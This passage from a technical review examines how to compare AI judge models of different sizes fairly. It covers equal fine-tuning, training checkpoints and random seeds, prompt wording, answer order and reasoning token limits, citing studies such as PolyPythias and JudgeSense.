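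The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model also tend to perform similarly after both receive the same training, so instruction tuning leaves little lasting advantage on the 24 benchmarks. On a score that summarises all of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B ranks first and its instruction-tuned version second, followed by the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B.

Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, and another whose ranking ran opposite to almost all the others. These exclusions may make the method look better than it is. The largest models had 14 billion parameters, and the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models or to full retraining. Researchers can apply the procedure to a closed model only if its provider allows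 fine-tuning.

### A version that needs no training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data affects the results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose reinforcement learning on the test questions instead, without the answers.

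The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. It then writes 32 answers to each test question. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for matching it. On GSM8K, this took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, compared with 32 times for ordinary training on examples.

The model practises on the test questions, so it might adapt only to those. Wang and Heckel therefore let models practise on half of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other half, where they did almost equally well. The procedure also raised the rank correlation between models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91.

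Various teams have trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter base model, to reason. These versions outscored the base model by 27 points on average when tested directly, but the lead nearly vanished after all the models had equal practice. Differences in testing may explain part of the change, because the direct scores came from earlier publications. In a similar comparison with a Llama model, the base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on one benchmark after practice, while the version trained to reason fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Running both tests under identical conditions would show how much of the shrinking gap is due to practice.

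Models distilled from a stronger model kept their lead, so equal practice may not remove the effect of distillation from comparisons across Qwen3 model sizes.

### What equal practice could do to a judge

None of these studies trained judges, and rewarding a judge for giving its most common answer looks risky. The method works when a model's errors are scattered and its correct answers agree. A judge that consistently prefers the longer answer would be rewarded for that preference on every question. The smallest Qwen3 judge is a reason for concern, because it repeated almost all its errors on LLMBar from one vote to the next.

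Training on the majority answer can destroy a model's judgement. When Wang and Heckel left out the one question with a known answer on a medical benchmark, one model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses after training. On a multiple-choice benchmark, they rotated the options during training to keep models from always choosing the same letter. A judge that compares two answers would need at least the same precaution.

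Ordinary training on human verdicts avoids rewarding the model's own majority verdict, but it teaches the judge any errors the raters share. If every training question came with a verdict, the training would probably also discourage abstention and so remove one of the behaviours the 2024 study set out to measure.

A score taken after equal practice measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, and they recommend reporting it beside the direct score. A company that will use a judge as released needs the direct score. If a larger judge leads only in the direct test, a company that can fine-tune its own judge may do as well with the smaller one.

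## Training checkpoints and repeated training runs

Equal practice removes differences in how familiar models are with a test, but released models also differ in their pre-training text. Researchers can control for this when a developer publishes both the training data and checkpoints saved during training. They can give the same arguments to one model at many points in training, so that its judgement changes while its size stays fixed. They can also compare models of different sizes at points where they have been trained on exactly the same text.

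### Suites with public checkpoints

The classic suite is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained its ten models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, and that EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before the first step, ten at early steps that double from 1 to 512, and one at every 1,000th step.

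Anyone running these models should check the numerical precision. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) runs them at 32 bits because of a known problem with the 16-bit precision used in training.

Pythia contains only base models, but newer suites also publish checkpoints from post-training. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 86.4 on MMLU in the team's own tests, close to the 88.8 of Qwen3's 32-billion model, so this suite includes a model strong enough to be a useful judge. The models in the previous generation, OLMo 2, are weaker but come in more sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, each with a checkpoint after every main stage of post-training.

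Two suites from autumn 2026 are similarly open. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with a separate download for each post-training stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does the same for a mixture-of-experts model. Delphi, from the open research project Marin, consists instead of many base models trained at fixed compute budgets. *Meta Models* (2026) reports 88 runs, including three seeds at each of its second- and third-largest budgets.

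| Suite | Parameters | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Ten sizes, 14 million to 12 billion | Pre-training only, 154 per model |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Pre-training and each post-training stage |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Pre-training and each post-training stage |
| Apertus 1.5 | Includes an 8-billion model | Pre-training and each post-training stage |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion total, 2.8 billion active | Each major stage, including reinforcement learning |
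| Delphi | Up to 25 billion | Pre-training only, with several seeds at some large budgets |

These releases include the intermediate post-training checkpoints that the Llama 3.1 experiment lacked. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters through each stage of post-training. Olmo 3 is especially useful because three kinds of post-training start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. One trains the model to reason at length, another trains it to hold conversations, and the third applies reinforcement learning without first training it on examples of good responses.

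### Ten seeds at five sizes

EleutherAI originally trained each Pythia model once, so a difference between two sizes could be partly due to chance. To measure the effect of chance, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each run used a different seed, which changed the starting parameter values and the shuffling of the documents. With the original runs, this gives ten seeds per size. The 45 new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints.

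The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks. On four of them, models of every size did no better than guessing. On the other four, larger models scored higher, and models of the same size trained with different random seeds had similar average accuracy.

Their individual answers were much less alike. The researchers used Cohen's κ to compare each seed's answers with those of the original run. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

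The researchers flagged a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on a benchmark was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two runs qualified, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, which has 410 million parameters. Their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, had jumped suddenly during training. If either had been the only run at that size, a comparison across model sizes would have underestimated the benefit of going from 160 to 410 million parameters.

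Statistics of the parameters showed that something was wrong with these two runs long before their accuracy fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so this method wouldn't save much computing time.

### Equal accuracy with different verdicts

Suppose two versions of a model, trained with different seeds, each judge the same 200 pairs of answers, and each picks the first answer half the time. If they agree on 150 pairs, κ is 0.5.

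| | Second seed right | Second seed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First seed right | 115 | 25 |
| First seed wrong | 25 | 35 |

Each judge is right on 140 of the 200 pairs (70%), but they give opposite verdicts on 50 pairs (25%). A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would not show this difference, but a student whose essay is in one of those 50 pairs would get a different result depending on a random number.

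Disagreement between seeds on single answers is also the baseline for judging disagreement between model sizes. Suppose a larger model disagrees with a smaller one on 50 of 200 philosophical arguments. If two seeds of the smaller model would disagree on about as many, most of those 50 differences may have nothing to do with size, and reading them for signs of deeper understanding could mislead.

The κ of 0.5 comes from very small models, and larger ones probably vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predicted probabilities of five seeds at each PolyPythias size. The seeds grew more alike between steps 16 and 256, when the models were mostly learning how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they learned to use context. After that, seeds of the larger models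 slowly became more alike again, while seeds of the smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had started. The models' predictions of the text improved throughout training, even while the seeds were growing apart.

The gain from size is slow, though. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much the loss improves when they average the predictions of several models, which is larger when the models disagree more. This disagreement follows a power law:

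disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

N is the number of parameters, and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. For Pythia it was 0.138, so a model with ten times as many parameters has about 27% less disagreement between seeds. Halving the disagreement would take about 150 times as many parameters. These figures are for predicted probabilities and can't be converted directly into κ, but they give little reason to expect that the seed stops mattering in models large enough to be used as judges.

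Average accuracy isn't always stable, either. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences across eight random seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy still varied substantially when the models read the data in the same order and differed only in their starting values. Any calculation of how many models are needed to establish a trend has to account for this variation.

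Training a large model several times is expensive. A cheaper shortcut is to train one model part of the way, then continue from that point several times with different data orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on small models. According to their fitted formula, runs that shared the first half of training disagreed about 63% less than fully separate runs. A researcher who used the shortcut to measure how much results vary by chance would therefore greatly underestimate the variation.

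### Performance that falls during training

More training usually helps, but on some tasks it makes a model worse. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) were among the first to look for such declines, in *Emergent Inabilities?*. They tested eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between 4 and 300 billion tokens. Ten of their twelve tasks had won the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The other two were versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses facts over popular misconceptions.

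One task, Hindsight Neglect, tests something close to ordinary judgement. The model reads the odds and outcome of a person's bet and decides whether the person should have taken it. In the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad one wins, so a model that judges by the outcome answers incorrectly.

The researchers predicted accuracy on each task from log model size, log training tokens, and their interaction. On five tasks, including Hindsight Neglect and both versions of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell with model size and with training, and the decline during training was faster in larger models. On another task, in which a model must repeat a text without correcting its mistakes, only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse with more training.

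The declines on some tasks are large, but the statistics overstate how certain they are. Each analysis treated 64 checkpoints as separate observations, although they came from only eight training runs. The interactions for Hindsight Neglect and one version of TruthfulQA had p-values of about 0.01, and might not remain significant in an analysis that accounted for this. Michaelov and Bergen warn that a single run per size may have quirks. They also chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so the study doesn't show how common such declines are.

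The newer PolyPythias results only partly match this pattern. Accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and it dropped most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to saturation, in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the range of outputs it must produce. That decline should disappear as models get larger, whereas the one Michaelov and Bergen found gets worse.

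Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, found another decline after post-training. They pre-trained 1-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text, gave them all the same mathematical training, and tested them on unfamiliar tasks such as logic and reading tables. After reinforcement learning, the most common of 16 answers was right 31.6% of the time for the model pre-trained on 160 billion tokens and 29.9% for the one pre-trained on 320 billion. Accuracy from a single answer was almost the same, at 28.2% and 28.3%. With one training run for each amount of text, a difference of less than two points could easily be luck.

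### Why a checkpoint is not a finished smaller model

Using a checkpoint from the middle of training in place of a model trained on less text saves compute, but the checkpoint's training is unfinished. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lets the parameters settle. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve over the whole run, so halfway through it is still about halfway between its highest and lowest values. As Qi and colleagues point out, such a checkpoint may perform worse than a model that completed its schedule on the same number of tokens. Improvement over the course of training can therefore reflect the falling learning rate as well as the additional text.

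Qi and colleagues avoided this by training more than 100 models from scratch, each with its own complete schedule. *Gemstones*, by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, provides over 4,000 checkpoints of models with up to 2 billion parameters, including versions with different learning rates and with a final cooldown. With Pythia, comparing models of different sizes at the same step is safer than comparing different steps, because models at the same step are at the same point in their schedules.

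Very early checkpoints can also give answers that understate what the model has learned. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the last part of a model, which scores each possible next token based on the model's internal state. They gave the 1-billion Pythia model the words "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and it scored "is" higher than the correct "are". When they kept the internal state and replaced only the readout with the one from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The early model had already encoded that the subject was plural but couldn't yet express it. Researchers who use a model's answers to date the start of good judgement could therefore date it too late.

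Neighbouring checkpoints are also noisy. In the 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, MMLU scores moved by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next, and on another benchmark two designs could be told apart only by averaging over five checkpoints. Averaging reduces this noise but doesn't create independent evidence, because all the checkpoints in a run share the same starting values and data order. For a claim about size in general, 154 checkpoints from one run therefore still count as one run. They are still worth using, because *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that including intermediate checkpoints makes predictions of a model's performance more accurate.

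The best-controlled models are weak, which is the most serious limit for research on judgement. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) leaves out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they perform poorly, and that cutoff excludes four of the five PolyPythias sizes. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one Delphi model, states that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations of training compute. By Epoch AI's rule, training the largest PolyPythias model took only about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. If all the judges are guessing, researchers cannot learn from a flat trend how judgement changes with size.

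Researchers can learn more from weak models by recording the probability they give to the correct verdict. The Delphi team does this because these probabilities can improve smoothly while accuracy stays at chance. The method doesn't always show gradual improvement, though. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still saw a sudden rise on MMLU when they scored probabilities. A trend among small base models may also not continue in large models that have learned to reason before they answer.

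### Equal tokens, equal compute or equal loss

Researchers who compare model sizes using checkpoints or specially trained models have to decide whether to hold training tokens or compute equal. Training both models on the same text takes more compute for the larger one, so equalizing compute means training the smaller one on more text. Qi and colleagues made both comparisons with models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows how often the most common of 16 answers to each mathematics problem was correct, after the models had the same post-training.

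| Comparison | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pre-training compute (320 and 80 billion tokens) | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Equal tokens (80 billion each) | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Equal tokens (160 billion each) | 22.5% | 34.8% |

The larger model scores five points lower than the smaller one in the first comparison and twelve points higher in the last. Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models do better only after enough pre-training. This result depends heavily on the 4-billion-parameter model's jump from 20.0% to 34.8% when its pre-training text was doubled. Repeating the 20.0% run with a second seed would show whether that score was unlucky.

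Training every model on the same number of tokens answers the scientist's question most directly, because the models then differ in size and little else. But with many passes over a small dataset, a larger model could judge worse because it has overfitted, fitting its training text too closely to do well on new text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), models of different sizes trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion after fewer than four.

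Comparing models trained with equal compute suits a developer with a fixed budget who has to choose between a larger model and more training text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) provides 255 models for such comparisons, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and Delphi extends the range to 10²³.

To compare models at equal loss, the researcher picks a checkpoint of each size that predicts text equally well. If the larger model still judges better, size must add something beyond better prediction. Snell and colleagues compared checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters this way. At the same loss, all three sizes performed similarly on MMLU and on school mathematics, both when prompted with examples and after extra training on the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some abilities appear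 once loss falls below a threshold, whatever the model's size.

If judgement behaves like these tests, a larger model judges better mainly because it predicts text better, and a smaller model with enough training could catch up. None of these studies tested this on arguments or long-range forecasts. Models can be matched by loss only within the same suite, since loss depends on the tokenizer and the text used to measure it.

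Unfinished training is a particular problem when comparing models at equal loss, because a large model usually reaches a given loss earlier in its training schedule than a small one. A grid of fully trained models avoids this. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses a grid of seven model sizes and five amounts of training text per parameter, and includes only checkpoints whose learning rate has fully decayed. With such a grid, researchers can match models on tokens, compute or loss and check whether the trend in judgement depends on which one they match.

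## Prompt wording, answer order and thinking budget

Even if two models differ only in size, the test can favour one of them through the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers or the amount of text a judge may write. Each of these choices can therefore create a trend across model sizes or hide one.

### The best wording depends on the model

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. The basic prompt contained only the question and the two answers. Another condition added a rubric, a list of criteria written for that kind of question.

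| Questions and prompt | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Gap between smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, basic prompt | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% | 36 points |
| Safety, with rubric | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% | 51 points |
| Chat, basic prompt | 64.0% | 86.5% | 95.1% | 31 points |
| Chat, with rubric | 71.0% | 87.3% | 93.2% | 22 points |

The rubric widened the gap on safety questions and narrowed it on chat questions. The effect of size depends on the prompt, so neither prompt gives the true effect.

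Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found a similar interaction over a wider range of sizes. They started with 37 general-purpose models and five prompts, asking each model to judge, for example, whether an answer encourages harm or reveals personal information. After dropping the weaker models and prompts, they compared 12 models on three prompts: a basic one, one with detailed criteria and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Models with at least 32 billion parameters scored highest with the more complex prompts, especially the step-by-step one. Most smaller open models did better with the basic or detailed-criteria prompt, though Qwen2.5 14B did best with the step-by-step one.

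The evidence for a boundary at 32 billion parameters is thin. Only three of the 12 models were open models of that size or larger, and one person labelled all 534 test items. Selection also removed almost every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, partly for low average scores across all five prompts, so the final comparison provides little evidence about the smallest judges. Formatting errors may also explain some of the difference. On a set of 34 attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, many models of up to 32 billion parameters gave a correctly formatted reply only 74% to 85% of the time when asked to reason step by step.

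*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the best prompt templates failed to transfer even between models of the same family, so using a single family doesn't ensure that one prompt suits every model.

### Separating wording from noise

A judge whose verdicts change when someone rewords the prompt is hard to compare with other judges. *JudgeSense* measures this sensitivity on 880 items: 250 statements to check for accuracy, 250 summaries to rate for coherence from 1 to 5, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance, and 130 pairs of answers to compare for quality. Each task has five wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Fact-check the statement below." Each item is paired with two of its task's wordings, chosen at random, and each of the 25 judges answers twice under each wording.

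The repeats are necessary because a judge may contradict itself even when the prompt stays the same. Let pₖ be the probability that a judge gives verdict k under the first wording, and qₖ the probability under the second. Two answers to the first wording agree with probability Σpₖ², two answers to the second with probability Σqₖ², and one answer to each with probability Σpₖqₖ. The score is agreement across wordings minus average agreement on the same wording:

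score = Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

The expected score is 0 if both wordings lead to the same verdict probabilities and negative otherwise. Almost any rewording changes the probabilities slightly, so a nonzero score means little by itself. The researchers therefore treat differences smaller than 0.02 as unimportant, a limit they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

Subtracting the noise makes a noisy judge look more stable than it is. This would happen, for example, if rewording changed a judge's preferred verdict on 20% of yes-or-no questions and the judge also sometimes gave the opposite of its preferred verdict at random.

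| Random reversals | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wordings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| About 5% of answers | 0.90 | 0.74 | −0.16 |
| 20% of answers | 0.68 | 0.61 | −0.07 |

Rewording has the same effect on the judge's preferences in all three rows, but the noisiest judge appears almost three times as stable as the noiseless one. If small judges are noisier, this could easily distort a trend across model size. *JudgeSense* guards against this by not interpreting a score when the judge agrees with itself on the same wording less than 90% of the time. In the example, a judge at that threshold still shows four fifths of the effect of rewording.

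The researchers saw the same problem in practice when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program, which sent the items in batches of 50, instead of calling the model directly. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 0.79 to 0.56, but its agreement with itself fell further, from almost 1.00 to 0.68. Its score therefore rose from −0.206 to −0.124, even though its answers had become less consistent.

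### Results from 25 judges and one size ladder

Of the 98 combinations of judge and task with a score, 87 met the 0.90 threshold.

| Task | Judges above the threshold | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factual accuracy | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 |

Rewording a coherence prompt lowered agreement by about 18 percentage points beyond the judge's own noise. Much of this comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for a judge's ratings to vary. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average change shrank to −0.074. After they allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer, only the coherence and accuracy results were clearly larger than the 0.02 limit.

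The Qwen3 ladder shows no steady improvement with size. Dashes mark judges that fell below the threshold.

| Parameters | Factual accuracy | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | −0.060 | — | −0.032 | — |
| 14 billion | −0.042 | — | −0.004 | −0.050 |
| 32 billion | −0.044 | −0.272 | −0.036 | −0.027 |

Only two tasks have scores for all three sizes, and most of the differences are small. The missing scores also limit the comparison, because they belong to smaller judges whose results were too noisy to interpret. Before the subtraction, agreement rose with size on all four tasks, both on the same wording and across wordings. A larger judge would therefore have been more likely to give the same verdict when two colleagues worded the prompt differently. But size didn't reliably reduce the part of the disagreement that comes from wording.

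*JudgeSense* can't identify the best prompt wording for each model size, because each item appears in only two of the five wordings. It also measures consistency rather than validity.

### Faults in the first version

The first version, from April 2026, used nine judges and did not correct for noise. Its researchers later withdrew the data because of faults that could easily recur in other experiments.

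One of the accuracy prompts asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the response was wrong, while "yes" to the other prompts meant it was right. A judge that answered both correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. Eight of the nine judges seemed to change their verdict on about 37% of the pairs of prompts. Such a uniform result across different models suggested a fault in the test, and after correction each of the eight judges' verdicts agreed perfectly across the prompts.

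On the two tasks that compare answers, eight of the nine judges always chose answer A and so looked perfectly stable. The order of the answers was fixed, so nobody could tell whether the judges preferred the first position or the first answers were better. One judge listed as Mistral 7B had also been run under the name Mistral Small, which makes any comparison by size unreliable.

In a later version, the researchers tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. When they tested 25 judges, the differences between judges were about as large as those between tasks, so they withdrew that claim as well.

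While rebuilding the benchmark, the researchers found another fault by checking how well simple rules that ignore the meaning of the text could score. The program rotated through the pairs of wordings in step with the correct answers, so the wording alone revealed the answer. Experimenters should assign prompts to questions at random and run the same check.

### Whether rigid scoring is to blame

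Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of each question. The usual way to score ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is to count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. When the model wrote a free answer and another model checked it against the key, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to 0.5.

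Rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 for the same models. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three closed models, which widen the spread of ability and so make rankings easier to reproduce. On mathematics problems, a carefully written program ranked models as consistently as the checking model did, so a better program may be enough.

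Their argument explains much of the older evidence, but a stable average can hide changes in individual answers, as it does between seeds. When people checked a sample of the free answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%. The four open models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether sensitivity changes with size.

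Rigid scoring can still affect judges' results. *JudgeSense* counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. On relevance, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to one group of prompts were unreadable, compared with 12% of its replies to the other group. Its score of −0.158 may therefore mostly reflect format. The threshold excluded this result because the judge agreed with itself only 79% of the time.

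### Showing the answers in both orders

A judge that compares two answers should see every pair in both orders, so that researchers can count the verdicts that change after the swap, which *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls position flips. Randomising the order once per pair keeps a position preference from favouring one set of answers on average, but it can't show which verdicts depend on the order.

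A judge's preference for the first or second answer doesn't carry over between tests. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on answer order for 329 pairs, and it favoured the second answer in 273 of them. A correction estimated on one test could therefore make the bias worse on another.

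Researchers must also decide how to score a flip. Suppose a small judge is right in both orders on 50% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and flips on 30%. A larger judge is right in both on 70%, wrong in both on 18%, and flips on 12%. If each order counts separately, their accuracies are 65% and 76%, a gap of 11 points. If a pair counts only when the judge is right in both orders, the gap is 20 points. The first score suits a company that will ask once in random order, while the second suits one that will ask twice and discard contradictory verdicts. Reporting the flip rate beside either score lets readers see how much of the gap comes from flips.

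Prompt style, model size and answer order can interact. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They put the correct option in the same position for every question, and the table shows how much accuracy varied, in percentage points, when they changed that position.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
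|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

With five examples, the smallest model seems far more biased than the largest, but with step-by-step reasoning the difference is about two points. These figures come from exam questions, so they may not apply to judging.

Reasoning also reduces judges' order bias but doesn't remove it. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 83% of pairs without extended reasoning and 91% with it. Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would choose the first answer between 45% and 55% of the time, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. DeepSeek V3.2 was furthest from an even split, at 9 percentage points away.

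### Limits on reasoning and output

Turning reasoning on can also change how accuracy varies with model size. On the hardest chat comparisons in the Jayarao study, it raised accuracy by 2 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 14 at 1.7 billion and 19 at 4 billion. But on questions in the reasoning category, all three sizes gained about 20 points.

On many services, reasoning and the final verdict share one output limit, so a judge may reach the limit before it answers. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 512 tokens on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 99.0% when the model finished and 31.8% when it reached the limit. The unfinished problems were probably harder too, so the limit doesn't explain the whole difference.

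The same token limit can affect some models much more than others. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. At the highest limit, Qwen3 32B still didn't finish its answers to 59.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Counting unfinished answers as wrong would make the larger model look better for a reason that has little to do with size. Leaving them out would favour Qwen3, because the questions it finishes are probably easier.

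The study therefore reports accuracy on all questions, on those each model finished, and on those that all the models finished. The last comparison uses the same questions for every model, but it may leave out hard ones on which a larger model would have had an advantage.

A better solution is to raise the limit until it stops affecting the results. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another experiment in the paper, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left 99.47% of the results unchanged and used only 2.9 more tokens per answer on average. A generous limit may add few tokens, since models that finish early don't use the full amount.

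Researchers should check how often models run out of tokens separately for each set of questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gave eight models 32,768 tokens. Each ran out on fewer than 1% of problems in one mathematics test, but the four reasoning models ran out on 7% to 11% of harder competition problems.

*JudgeSense* instead gave every judge 1,024 tokens and switched off reasoning where the provider allowed this. The first version's 20-token limit sometimes cut off DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, before it reached a verdict. Switching reasoning off makes the comparison more equal, but it doesn't show how well the judges would do in a product that leaves reasoning on. To find that out, a company needs to compare them at the settings it will use and include the cost of the reasoning.

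### Three ways to choose prompts

A researcher can use one fixed prompt, test every model with a random sample of prompts, or find the best prompt for each model. Suppose there are four models, 1,000 test questions and 12 candidate prompts, and every model sees both answer orders. To find the best prompt for each model, the researcher uses 200 questions outside the test set.

| Policy | Calls to the models | What it compares | Main weakness |
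|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 8,000 | Models with that prompt | The prompt may suit one size |
| All 12 prompts for every model | 96,000 | Models with a typical prompt | Includes prompts that a careful user would reject |
| Best prompt for each model | 27,200 | Models after tuning | Needs extra labelled questions, and the choice may be lucky |

A fixed prompt makes sense for a company that already knows which prompt it will use. It is the weakest choice for a claim about model size in general, because adding questions doesn't show whether another prompt would change the result.

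With a random sample of prompts, the researcher can measure how much the gap between two sizes varies from one prompt to another. If the standard deviation of that gap is s, the uncertainty from the choice of prompts is:

s / √(number of prompts)

If s is 6 points, one prompt leaves an uncertainty of 6 points, and 12 prompts reduce it to about 1.7. Zhou and colleagues used 15 wordings in their study of base and post-trained models. A smaller design gives each question one randomly chosen prompt and uses the same assignment for every model. It takes only 8,000 calls and still averages over prompts, but it measures each prompt's effect less precisely. In either design, the result applies only to prompts like those in the pool, so testing 12 rewordings of a basic request won't show how a detailed rubric would affect the result.

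Choosing the best prompt for each model can nearly erase the score gap between a small model and a large one. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3 4B scored 44.9% with the standard prompt and Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7%. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they scored 68.6% and 68.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was enough to bring them to 66.2% and 68.5%, so most of the change didn't require an elaborate search. The Qwen model is also newer, which may partly explain why it caught up.

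Automatic prompt search can produce a worse prompt than the standard one. One method, using only 35 validation questions, selected a prompt for Llama that scored just 56.5%, below the standard prompt. The automatic methods did not use the test questions, but Aali and colleagues picked the best of the five methods by test score, which makes the final figures slightly too optimistic. A stricter comparison would also choose the method on separate data.

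In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for five models on eight datasets. The average Kendall's τ between the model rankings before and after tuning the instructions was only 0.23, and a model with 8 billion parameters came first on school mathematics problems, ahead of one with 123 billion. They ran each prompt search once, so some of these changes could be due to chance. They also used GPT-4o to suggest improvements, and its suggestions may suit some models better than others.

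A fair comparison gives every model the same amount of prompt tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested models that convert text into numbers for search, and found that giving one model its best prompt and the others the default prompt changes the ranking. A developer who tunes a prompt on their newest, largest judge and reuses it for the smaller ones could produce an apparent size trend in the same way.

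## Refusals, abstentions and unreadable answers

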